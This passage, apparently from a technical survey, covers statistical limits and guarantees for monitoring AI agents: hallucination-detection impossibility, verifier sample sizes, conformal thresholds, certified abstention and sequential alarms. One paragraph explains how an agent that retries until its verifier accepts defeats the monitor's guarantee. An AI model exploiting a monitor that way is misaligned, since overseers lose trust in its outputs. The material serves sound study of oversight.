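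The theorem does not settle whether the correction is worthwhile overall. Case B also meets its condition, since 50% is below 80%, and the precision of "delivery" falls to 74%, but the number of correct labels among the flagged messages rises from 20 to 50. *Position* (Chuprov, Lange and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem for the claim that accurate error detection may lower overall performance when labels can't be reassigned well. Case A is an example, but a fall in the new label's precision does not by itself show that overall performance fell.

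Case A is a natural result of good training, because a well-trained classifier already picks the most probable label. A condition may identify a group in which that label is less reliable than usual but the second choice is even less reliable. With only two labels the problem disappears, because if a flag is right more than half the time, the other label is the better choice.

Sometimes every label available to a model is wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a vehicle whose vision model has no category for dogs. The paper concludes that the response to such inputs should not depend on a better estimate. The vehicle needs an action, such as braking, that is safe even without that estimate.

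A language model can write a new answer instead of choosing from a list, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Its second attempt may well be better, but the flag alone doesn't guarantee that.

### Learning from correct examples alone

Correct text is plentiful, while marked errors take experts' time. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn from correct examples alone. A hallucination here is any false statement that a model outputs. They set the problem up as a game:

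1. Both sides know a list of languages *L₁*, *L₂*, and so on. Each language is a set of statements and represents one way the world might be, in which exactly those statements are true. An adversary secretly picks one of them, *K*, as the real one.
2. The adversary also picks *G*, the set of all statements the model can output. The model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*.
3. At each step, the adversary shows the detector one statement from *K*. It chooses the order, but every statement in *K* must appear eventually.
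4. The detector may ask whether particular statements belong to *G* or to a listed language. It then gives a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, and receives no feedback.

The detector succeeds if it gives only finitely many wrong verdicts, whatever the adversary picks. It does not have to detect when it has made its last mistake.

For example, let the statements be the positive whole numbers and let *Lᵢ* contain the multiples of *i*. If *K* is the set of even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, and one that outputs the multiples of 3 does.

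Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists if and only if the languages are identifiable in the limit, which means that a learner shown the same examples can eventually settle on *K*. Gold introduced this learning problem in 1967, and Angluin showed in 1980 that it can be solved exactly when each language has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller listed language inside it contains in full.

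The list of multiples meets Angluin's condition, so Karbasi and colleagues are mistaken in presenting it as a case in which detection is impossible. The number *i* is a tell-tale for *Lᵢ*, since any listed language that contains *i* also contains every multiple of *i*. A learner only has to guess the smallest number it has seen. Once the adversary shows *i*, the guess is right and never changes.

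The theorem is unaffected, and other lists do defeat every detector. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, a 2025 paper, builds examples from the integers and subsets of them. A simple list of this kind contains the set of all positive whole numbers and every set that leaves out exactly one of them. Consider a model that can output every number. It hallucinates unless *K* is the full set, and the adversary can proceed as follows:

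1. It holds back the number 1 and shows 2, 3, 4 and so on. If it continued like this forever, *K* would be the set without 1, so a successful detector must at some point give the verdict "hallucinates".
2. When that happens, the adversary shows 1 and holds back the smallest number it has not yet shown. For the same reason, the detector must eventually give the verdict "hallucinates" again.
3. The adversary repeats this forever. Every number appears in the end, so *K* is the full set and the model does not hallucinate, but the detector has given the wrong verdict infinitely often.

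The detector fails because no number of true statements can establish whether a statement it hasn't seen is false or merely late.

The first direction of the equivalence with identification turns a learner into a detector. The detector feeds the examples to the learner and takes its current guess at *K*. At step *t*, it checks the first *t* statements of the domain and gives the verdict "hallucinates" if the model can output one that lies outside the guess. Once the guess has settled on *K*, a model without false statements always passes, and a model with a false statement fails as soon as the check reaches that statement.

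A detector can be turned into a learner. The learner discards every language that lacks an example it has already seen. It then runs the detector on each remaining language as if that language were a model's output set, and guesses the first one on the list that passes. Suppose the list is the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3, and so on, and *K* is the set of multiples of 4. The learner discards the multiples of 3 when the adversary shows 4. It never discards the multiples of 1 or of 2, because they contain all of *K*, but they also contain numbers outside *K*, so the detector eventually flags them as hallucinating. The multiples of 4 are then the first to pass. The argument works in general because only finitely many languages precede *K* on the list.

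Detection from correct examples alone is impossible only for lists that fail Angluin's condition, although Karbasi and colleagues think most lists fail it. Accounts of the theorem sometimes leave out this condition. For example, *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, another 2025 paper, describes such detection as provably impossible without qualification.

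### What labelled errors add

In a second version of the game, the adversary shows every statement in the domain, true or false, with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector then exists for every countable list of languages. It returns "hallucinates" once it has seen a statement labelled false that the model can output. Any false statement the model can output will eventually appear with its label.

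This detector looks statements up and never generalizes from one error to another. The theorem therefore depends on a label for every false statement, and no training set has them all. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a related problem with partial labels. The learner sees examples of a true language and a harmful one, and its target is the set of statements that are true and not harmful. The paper proves that no learner can always identify the target, even with the harmful examples as negative examples, because some statements outside the target may never appear.

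The same thing happens with the list of whole numbers. Suppose the domain also includes negative numbers, which count as false in every candidate world, and an expert labels them all as errors. The labels rule out no candidates, so the adversary's strategy still works. Labelled errors help only if they distinguish between candidate worlds that the true statements leave open.

Feedback can also be less specific than a label. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, but the learner never finds out which. Suppose two candidate worlds have no true statements in common. A single statement known to be true would identify the actual world, but if every pair combines a statement from each world, the pairs fit both worlds equally well. If a model outputs only statements that are true in the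 first world, a detector would have to report no errors if that world is actual and errors if the second is, based on identical evidence.

Li and colleagues also let the adversary corrupt some of the pairs. For some lists, a learner can tolerate any finite number of corrupted pairs. If infinitely many pairs are corrupted, any two languages become indistinguishable, however rarely the corruption occurs. Human graders never stop making mistakes, but an adversary doesn't usually choose those mistakes, and random mistakes are much less damaging.

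### From the game to a deployed detector

The game allows for examples arranged to defeat the detector. Nobody arranges real training text this way, but Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold for randomly drawn examples, by techniques from earlier work. The model in the game also receives no prompts, which they regard as a simplification that makes detection easier. The negative result should therefore extend to models with prompts, though they leave the proof to future work.

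Requiring success only in the limit strengthens the impossibility result, because even unlimited time and computing power would not help, but it makes the positive result much weaker. If the model's only false statement is the billionth on the labelled list, the detector is wrong for nearly a billion steps, and nobody can tell from its verdicts when it has become correct.

The largest difference from real monitoring is that the verdict covers everything the model could ever output, while an operator wants to know which answers are wrong, or how often. A language model that samples its tokens usually gives every possible text some probability, however small. Its output set then includes false statements, so the correct verdict is "hallucinates" before the game begins.

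The impossibility does not hold for a single answer. A detector can call the answer false until it appears among the true examples, and true from then on. This detector is eventually correct for every list of languages, but it is useless because the operator needs a verdict before delivering the answer. The theorem therefore does not rule out monitors that judge individual answers from correct examples, though detection in the limit would be of little help to them.

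Karbasi and colleagues suggest a version that can be far easier, in which the detector only has to notice when the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold. In the list of whole numbers, for example, at most one statement is false, so the density of hallucinations among infinitely many outputs is zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) develops a theory of error rates for generating statements, though not for detecting false ones. It shows that for every rate above zero, some collection of languages allows generation at that error rate but no lower. Those collections are all uncountable, because a generator can avoid all but finitely many errors on any countable list of infinite languages. Generation is easier than detection in this setting because a generator can keep to safe statements, while a detector must find the line between true and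 false ones.

In practice, a detector trained only on true text needs some further assumption about what errors look like, because true text cannot reveal that the detector accepts too much. The theorem does not establish how many labelled errors would be enough.

### How many labels a detector needs

Separating true statements from false ones is a binary classification problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to errors in this kind of classification. Unlike the game, statistical learning theory can give sample sizes for the problem.

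Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this for verifiers that check a model's reasoning step by step and report the first faulty one. They assume that the learner chooses from a finite set of *H* candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and that experts have labelled each training example with its first fault, if any. To get an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs

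(ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

labelled examples. With a million candidates, an error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, that is 337. A candidate with a higher error rate agrees with all 337 labels with probability below 0.95^337, or about 3 in 100 million, so the chance that any of the million bad candidates survives is about 3%.

Balcan and colleagues also consider a stricter goal, which requires the verifier, on most problems, to accept most correct solutions and no faulty ones. If the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, the number of examples it needs can grow roughly in proportion to *H* instead of its logarithm, so a million candidates could require on the order of a million examples. If the learner sees a short, complete list of acceptable solutions for each problem, the number needed is again proportional to the logarithm, provided that the set of possible reasoning steps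 is finite. The complete list helps because it shows that every other solution is unacceptable, which a single correct solution does not.

Detectors can do well with few labels in a narrow domain. *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, a 2026 paper, trains a probe to detect hallucinated words in the output of a model that describes images. With 50 hallucinated and 50 non-hallucinated labelled tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on held-out images from the same benchmark, compared with 0.969 with about 2,400 of each. This result from one benchmark guarantees nothing about other tasks, but it shows that a detector can work without having every false statement labelled, which the game requires.

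The guarantee for labelled examples also assumes that the model does not react to the verifier. Balcan and colleagues point out that a model may revise a rejected step and try again until the verifier accepts. The accepted solution is then no longer a random draw from the source of the training examples. Suppose an agent gets a task wrong at every attempt, and its monitor has an independent 50% chance of missing each wrong answer. Over the five attempts allowed by the loop described earlier, the probability that a wrong answer gets through is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

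### Domains with a complete checker

Some tasks, such as sorting and the Sudoku grids mentioned earlier, need no learned detector because a program can check any output against a rule. A sorting checker confirms in one pass that no number is smaller than the one before it, then confirms that each number occurs as often as in the input. The second test is needed because an empty list passes the first. Together the tests define a correctly sorted list, so a monitor that applies both has false alarm and missed detection rates of zero. If the running example had such a checker, it would flag exactly the 200 wrong answers. Precision would rise by 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2, from 0.80 to 1, and the harness would withhold no right answers.

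Lean's kernel is a complete checker for formal proofs. A rejection shows that the proof is invalid, but the theorem may still be true and have another proof. Balcan and colleagues study learned verifiers because Lean accepts only formal language, while language models mostly reason in ordinary language.

Many software tasks have only partial checkers. A failed test reveals a fault if the test itself is correct, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. Computability theory also rules out a complete checker for most questions about what arbitrary programs do.

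Retries are safe when a complete checker exists. An agent can submit a thousand wrong lists or invalid proofs, choosing each in response to the last rejection, and the checker will reject them all. The agent may still run out of attempts before it finds a correct one.

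## Certified error rates and alarm rates

Most tasks have no complete checker, so a monitor will make mistakes on them. An engineer can still limit the rate of mistakes by setting the monitor's threshold on marked answers that were not used to train the agent or the monitor. The resulting guarantees hold for any monitor score, even a badly calibrated one, but a poor score leads to frequent abstention or many false alarms.

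### Split conformal prediction

Suppose an agent estimates how many minutes a repair will take, and its operator wants a range around each estimate that contains the true time in at least 95% of cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a standard method for this, split conformal prediction:

1. The engineer divides the marked cases into two parts and trains the model on one of them.
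2. The other part is the calibration set. For each case in it, the engineer records the gap between the estimate and the true time.
3. With 99 calibration cases, the engineer sorts the 99 gaps and takes the 95th smallest, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. Suppose this gap is 12 minutes.
4. Every new estimate gets a range of 12 minutes on either side.

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. The new gap is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 gaps. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the full argument. The new gap is therefore among the 95 smallest with probability 95%, and ties can only raise this probability. The proof holds regardless of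 the model's quality, but a poor model has larger gaps and so gets a wider range.

Training cases cannot also serve as calibration cases, because a model usually fits them more closely than new ones, so the gaps measured on them would be too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the simplest sufficient condition, which is that the training data are independent of both the calibration cases and the new case.

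The same ranking argument can limit a monitor's missed detection rate. For a rate of at most 10%, the engineer sorts the 200 wrong answers in the running example by confidence score, takes the 181st lowest score (0.9 × 201, rounded up), and has the monitor flag every new answer with that score or lower. The next wrong answer is equally likely to take any of 201 places in the ranking, so the monitor flags it with probability at least 181/201, or just over 90%.

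A rule with this guarantee can still raise many false alarms. The monitor in the example gives only two scores, 50% and 87.5%, and half of the wrong answers have the higher one. The 181st lowest score is therefore 87.5%, so the rule flags every answer. No wrong answer gets through, but the false alarm rate is 100%.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 200 wrong answers in each set and a score without ties, the true detection rate varies around 90% from set to set, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. An operator who wants assurance about the threshold in use needs a guarantee with a separate failure probability.

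### Coverage on average and for each kind of case

Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges might be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients are no more than 5% of the total. Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is the average over all cases, and not conditional coverage, which is coverage at each individual input. Likewise, a monitor that catches 90% of wrong answers could miss every wrong legal answer if legal answers make up less than a tenth of the wrong ones.

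Conditional coverage is impossible to guarantee for every possible source of cases, unless the ranges are useless. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, which says that the ranges would need infinite expected length at almost every input, apart from inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any source of cases and an input *x*. Choose a region around *x* so small that the marked data almost certainly contain no case from it.
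2. Imagine a second source that is identical, except that every outcome inside the region equals some distant value *v*.
3. The marked data almost certainly look the same under both sources, so the method gives the same range at *x*.
4. Under the second source, this range must contain *v* with probability 95%. Because of step 3, it must do so under the first source too, apart from a negligible difference.
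5. The value *v* could be any number. The range must therefore contain each number with probability of about 95%, which makes its expected length infinite.

Assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the input would rule out the second source, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption, as with calibration.

The argument also applies to monitors. Suppose a monitor had to catch 90% of the wrong answers to each prompt, whatever the source. For a prompt that isn't in the marked data, the source might be one in which the agent always gets that prompt wrong. The monitor would therefore have to flag the agent's answer with a probability of about 90%, even when the answer is right.

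Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of all cases, including groups whose members have nothing in common. A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone a 99.5% range. Then only 0.5% of all cases fall outside their ranges, and even if all of them belong to one such group, they make up at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

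A guarantee for each group becomes achievable once the engineer limits which groups it covers. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction to restricted classes of groups, such as patients similar to a given patient, and show that the prediction ranges have to widen as the class becomes more complex. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) treats the usual single threshold as a regression with only a constant term, then extends that regression to protect against a limited class of shifts. If the groups do not overlap, the engineer can calibrate each one separately. A monitor that has to catch 90% of wrong legal answers needs a threshold set on wrong legal answers, and at least nine of them, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of answers.

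### Searching for a threshold

In selective answering, the harness delivers an answer only if its score passes a threshold, so users care about the error rate among delivered answers. The engineer chooses a risk target α, the highest acceptable value of that rate, and a failure probability δ, the highest acceptable chance that calibration produces a threshold whose error rate exceeds α.

One simple approach is to choose the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the observed error rate at or below α. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tried this with scores based on how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. For one model on biomedical questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above strict targets. The model sometimes gave the same wrong answer in every sample, so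 these errors received the best possible score. The recorded rates may overstate the problem, because Phillips and colleagues entered the model's base error rate whenever a threshold let no answers through. Adding a probe trained on right and wrong answers brought the results closer to the targets, but the method still made no allowance for chance differences between the observed error rate and the rate on new questions.

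Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a search that includes such a margin:

1. Before looking at any results, the engineer fixes a grid of 200 thresholds between 0 and 1. Only thresholds with at least 20 calibration answers at or above them are candidates.
2. Starting with the highest candidate, the engineer computes the error rate among the *n* answers at or above it and adds the Hoeffding margin √(ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)).
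3. If the sum is at most α, the engineer certifies the threshold and moves to the next one down.
4. At the first failure, the search stops. The agent uses the lowest certified threshold, which delivers the most answers. If the first test fails, there is no certificate.

In the running example with δ = 10%, the 800 answers scored 87.5% have an error rate of 12.5% and a margin of 4.3 points, for a total of 16.8%. Including the other 200 raises the error rate to 20% and the total to 23.9%. With a target of 25%, the agent may answer everything. With a target of 20%, it has to withhold the 200 flagged answers, and with a target of 15%, it gets no certificate.

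Testing many thresholds would normally require a union bound, as the ten bins did, but the fixed order makes one unnecessary. The search stops at the first failure, so it can certify a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target only if the highest such threshold passes its test. That happens with probability at most δ.

This order can also make the search fail at the first candidate. If scores are finely spread, that candidate may have only about 20 answers above it, and Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 27 points. The search fails for any target below 27%, even if all 20 answers are right. A 5% target needs at least 600 answers above the first candidate, with no errors among them. An engineer could avoid some of these failures by starting at a lower threshold, provided the choice doesn't depend on which answers are right.

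### The abstention floor

Some targets force an agent to abstain often, however good its monitor is. Let μ be the base error rate, which is the error rate if the agent answers everything, and let *a* be the share of tasks on which it abstains. The errors fall into two groups:

- Among the delivered answers, errors make up at most α(1 − *a*) of all tasks, because the agent meets its target.
- Among the withheld answers, errors make up at most *a* of all tasks, even if every withheld answer is wrong.

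Together these give μ ≤ α(1 − *a*) + *a*, and solving for *a* gives

*a* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the running example, μ is 20%, so a 5% target requires the agent to abstain on at least 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of tasks. Over the 1,000 tasks, a perfect monitor would withhold 158 wrong answers, leaving 42 among the remaining 842, just under 5%. The example's actual monitor can't reach this target, because withholding everything it flags leaves an error rate of 12.5% and it does not distinguish among the remaining answers.

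Kotte calls the algebra elementary and recommends using it as a first check, before any calibration. For finding names in news text with a 10% target, the floor is 35.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model with a base error of 42%, and 15.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model with a base error of 24%. A better model lowers the floor by reducing the base error rate. A monitor can do the same if it prompts a successful second attempt, but otherwise a better monitor only brings an agent closer to the floor.

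### How often certification succeeds

Kotte tested the search on six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and eight datasets. The tasks were finding names in text, extracting data into a fixed format (JSON), answering factual questions, and answering multiple-choice questions. Six monitors supplied scores, including token probabilities and agreement between samples. The tests included 716 configurations with targets of 20% or lower, where a configuration is one combination of model, dataset, score and target. The failure probability was 10%.

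Kotte compared Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance plus a correction, and with a betting method. For 1,000 answers with 2% errors, Hoeffding's bound is 5.9% and the Bernstein bound is 3.8%, so only the Bernstein bound certifies a 5% target. In the betting method, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the next answer will have a loss below the target. If the true error rate is at or above the target, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units. Reaching ten units therefore counts as evidence that the true error rate is below the target.

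| Bound | Certified at targets up to 20% (of 716) | Certified at 30% (of 179) | Certified at 40% (of 179) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 42 | 57 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 35 | 48 |
| Betting | 80 | 41 | 55 |

At strict targets, even the best method certified only 11.2% of the configurations. At relaxed targets, Hoeffding's inequality did better than the Bernstein bound because the errors there vary more, so the Bernstein bound gains little from using the observed variance and its correction term still loosens it. No certified configuration exceeded its target on held-out answers from the same dataset, but most thresholds failed when Kotte applied them to a different dataset.

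The certificates were concentrated where the agent rarely fails. The 88 configurations with low-variance losses received 72 of the 80 betting certificates. JSON extraction, with an average loss of 3.3%, needed no abstention. For one set of factual questions with a base error of 80%, no configuration was certified.

Kotte attributes the scarcity of certificates on the harder tasks mainly to their high base error. That error sets a floor on abstention but doesn't rule out a certificate. The multiple-choice tasks had an average base error of 42%, so a perfect monitor could meet a 10% target by withholding 35.6% of the answers. The actual monitors were much weaker. Outside JSON extraction, the two scores based on token probabilities had AUROCs below 0.62, and agreement between samples had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.82. The search order probably prevented some certificates too, since none of the three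 bounds can certify a target of 20% or less from a first candidate with only 20 answers.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) shows how much the choice of bound can matter. It tests a method called CIC with seven models on two question-answering datasets, splitting each dataset at random 100 times. On factual questions with a 5% error target, Hoeffding's inequality certified no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, while an exact binomial calculation certified one in every split for four of them. The largest model tested had a base error of 8.8%, which puts its minimum abstention rate at 4%, but with the exact calculation it abstained on 38% of the questions. The gap reflects both the statistical margin and a score that ranks many right answers below wrong ones.

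CIC's theorem doesn't cover the algorithm that Dong and Shinnou ran. The theorem requires a grid of *K* thresholds fixed in advance and a failure probability of δ/*K* for each. The algorithm uses the calibration scores as thresholds, tests each at the full δ, and continues after failures. Dong and Shinnou justify the full δ by citing fixed-order testing, but the proof for that method requires stopping at the first failure.

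Their results also show a general limitation of failure probabilities, which are shares of all calibration attempts, including those that give no certificate. For one model on commonsense questions with a 5% target, 86 of the 100 splits gave no certificate, and the average error in the other 14 was 5.5%. A valid procedure with δ = 10% may produce a bad threshold in 10 splits out of 100, so if it produces a threshold in only 14, most of those could be bad. An operator who repeats failed attempts until one succeeds can therefore no longer rely on the failure probability.

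*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) fixes the share of questions that a model answers and derives a lower bound on its accuracy on those questions. The derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration sample as its true accuracy. If a model gets 70 of 100 calibration questions right, its true accuracy could easily be 65%, so the bound is an estimate that still needs a margin for sampling error.

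### Alarms during a run

A monitor that scores each step of an agent's run can stop a failing run early, but each score is another chance of a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of steps in successful runs, independently at each step, it will raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of successful runs with 20 steps. Successive scores usually depend on each other, which makes the share of runs with a false alarm lower than 64% but still higher than 5%.

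Calibrating the score doesn't solve the problem, even when the monitor checks each run only once. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a perfectly calibrated score assigns 99% of runs a 0.5% probability of success and the rest a 50% probability. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 low-scoring runs and 500 high-scoring runs succeed. An operator who stops every run with a success probability below 1% therefore stops about half of all successful runs.

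E-valuator turns any sequence of scores into an alarm with a limit on false alarms over the whole run. After each step *t*, it computes a density ratio:

*M_t* = (probability of the scores so far in failing runs) / (probability of the scores so far in successful runs)

Suppose each step gets a score of "low" or "high", independently of the others. Low scores occur at 60% of steps in failing runs and 20% of steps in successful ones. Each low score multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The ratio starts at 1, and the scores low, low, high, low, low take it to 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5.

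In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It never falls below zero, and its average stays at 1 whenever the gambler stops. If more than one run in 20 reached 20, those runs alone would bring the average above 1. This is Ville's inequality, which also underlies Kotte's betting method:

P(*M_t* ever reaches 1/α in a successful run) ≤ α

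With an alarm threshold of 20, the false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however long the run is. The sequence above triggers the alarm at the fifth step. Among all statistics with this kind of guarantee, the density ratio has the fastest-growing average logarithm in failing runs, so it tends to detect them early.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real agent. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a simple classifier for each step, which predicts from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. Ville's inequality doesn't hold for an estimated ratio, so they set the threshold from data:

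1. They set aside marked runs that played no part in training the classifiers, and keep the successful ones.
2. For each of these runs, they record the highest value that the ratio reached. An alarm goes off during a run exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold, so one number per run accounts for all the looks.
3. They sort the maxima and choose one as the threshold, using a binomial calculation to ensure that the true false alarm rate exceeds α with probability at most δ.

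The highest threshold this procedure can choose is the largest maximum in the sample. That threshold is too low only if all *n* runs have maxima below the level that a share α of successful runs exceed, which happens with probability at most (1 − α)^*n*. With both parameters at 5%, the engineer needs 0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4, which rounds up to 59 successful runs. With fewer, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 74 runs to produce 59 successes, and the classifiers need additional runs.

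These settings still allow a 5% chance that the threshold's false alarm rate is above 5%. Averaged over calibration sets, the false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most the sum of the two parameters, 10%. For an overall limit of 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues use α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which raises the minimum number of successful runs to 116.

The tests of E-valuator covered six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of question answering. The agents were two tool-using systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and the model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. A smaller Claude model scored the tool-using agents by estimating the probability of success after each tool call, and a model trained to judge reasoning steps scored Claude Sonnet 4. E-valuator kept the measured false alarm rate below its target on every dataset. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining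 several facts, with a false alarm target of 40%.

| Alarm rule | False alarm rate | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a version of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score, threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Setting the threshold from successful runs is enough to control false alarms, even with raw scores. Using the density ratio helps the alarm catch more failures. However, a target of 40% is too loose for many uses, since a false alarm rate of 31% means stopping almost a third of the runs that would have succeeded. On 5,000 mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs reduced token use by 16% and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%.

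### Missed detections and the reversed test

A limit on false alarms does not limit missed detections. An alarm that never goes off has a false alarm rate of zero and misses every failure. On HotpotQA, the raw score with a threshold set from successful runs stayed well within its false alarm limit but missed 64% of failing runs. If a monitor's scores look the same in successful and failing runs, an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate catches only 5% of failures. The guarantee still holds, and the operator can discover the problem only by also testing the alarm on failing runs.

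Sadhuka and colleagues note that an engineer can control missed detections instead by swapping the two hypotheses. The test then presumes that a run will fail until the scores provide enough evidence of success. The swap inverts the ratio, so in the earlier example each high score doubles it and each low score divides it by three. With a threshold of 20, the monitor clears a run after five high scores in a row, which take the ratio to 32. At most 5% of failing runs are ever cleared, and the harness can send every uncleared run to a person.

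This protects against missed failures but removes the limit on false alarms. A monitor with uninformative scores would now clear only about 5% of successful runs and refer the other 95% for review. The marked data must now include failing runs, because the threshold depends on the highest values reached in them. With both parameters at 5%, the engineer needs 59 failures, which would take about 295 runs for an agent that fails 20% of the time.

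An operator can also run both tests at once and act on whichever threshold a run crosses first. The limits on false alarms and on wrongly cleared runs both still hold, because stopping at one threshold cannot increase the chance of crossing the other. Some runs will finish without crossing either threshold, and neither guarantee limits how many of these a person has to review.

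## Guarantees when conditions change

A statistical certificate based on last month's marked answers covers this month's answers only if both come from the same source. Operators give agents new kinds of task, providers replace models, and tools start returning different data. Any of these changes can invalidate the certificate without any visible sign. Proofs about the harness still hold because they cover any model output. A proof about a monitor's network also holds, as long as the network's weights stay the same and its inputs stay inside the region stated in the proof.

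### Which premise breaks

Suppose the agent in the running example moves to harder work and its base error rate rises from 20% to 40%. The abstention floor for a 5% target rises from 15.8% to 36.8%, but the threshold stays where the engineer set it. If the monitor still flags half of the wrong answers and 12.5% of the right ones, it lets through 200 wrong answers and 525 right ones out of 1,000. The error rate among delivered answers rises from 12.5% to 27.6%, although the old certificate for this threshold guaranteed at most 20%.

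That certificate relied on exchangeability, which can fail for several reasons. One is covariate shift, in which the mix of tasks changes but the agent's failure rate on each kind of task stays the same. For example, hard tasks may become more common. The old marks can still be used to estimate the failure rate on each kind of task, so only the proportions need correcting.

A new model version or a changed tool weakens a guarantee more than a change in the mix of tasks does, because the same task may now produce a different answer with a different score. The old scores then apply to answers the agent no longer gives, and reweighting the tasks cannot correct for that.

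The agent's own actions can also break the assumption that cases are exchangeable. If an agent damages a shared configuration file on Monday, its tasks on Tuesday may fail as a result. The order of the cases then matters, even if the model and the kinds of task stay the same.

### Calibration on every sequence

These premises fail easily, so a guarantee that holds for any data would be valuable. In the 1980s, statisticians studied whether such guarantees are possible for forecasters who state a probability before each event and then learn whether it happened. A monitor that scores each answer before anyone marks it is in much the same position.

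In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), Oakes proved that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence of events. Such a rule always gives the same forecast after the same history, so anyone who knows the rule can predict the forecast and choose an outcome that contradicts it. If the event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half, it happens after every forecast of 0.3 and never after a forecast of 0.8. Every forecast level the rule uses is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

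A harness that acts on an agent's forecasts can make them less accurate. Suppose an agent predicts its chance of success before it starts each task, and the harness passes every task with a forecast below 0.5 to a stronger model. Those tasks will then succeed more often than the agent predicted.

Dawid had proved a more encouraging theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A forecaster who starts with a probability distribution over all future sequences and updates it correctly after each event must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. This is consistent with Oakes's result because the forecaster's own distribution gives a total probability of zero to the sequences on which the forecaster would be miscalibrated. In his reply to Oakes, *The Impossibility of Inductive Inference*, Dawid accepted that no single method succeeds on all data. In practice, his theorem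 guarantees calibration only if the forecaster's distribution fits the real source of the data well enough.

Foster and Vohra found a way around Oakes's result in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by letting the forecaster randomize. A later version by Foster works roughly as follows, with forecasts limited to a grid such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

1. The forecaster compares each level on the grid with how often the event has happened after forecasts at that level.
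2. If some level has matched its record exactly, the forecaster uses it.
3. Otherwise, the forecaster finds two neighbouring levels, of which the lower has been too low and the upper too high. Such a pair must exist, because a forecast of 0 can never be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low.
4. A weighted coin toss decides which of the two levels to use.

If the event happens, it either worsens the lower level's record or improves the upper level's, depending on the toss. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. An opponent who cannot see the toss cannot make every outcome harmful, and with suitable weights the expected effects nearly cancel. In the long run, the probability that the forecasts are calibrated to within about the grid spacing approaches one.

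The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but must choose each event without seeing the current toss. The forecaster must also learn every outcome. Under these conditions, the result holds regardless of how the events are generated.

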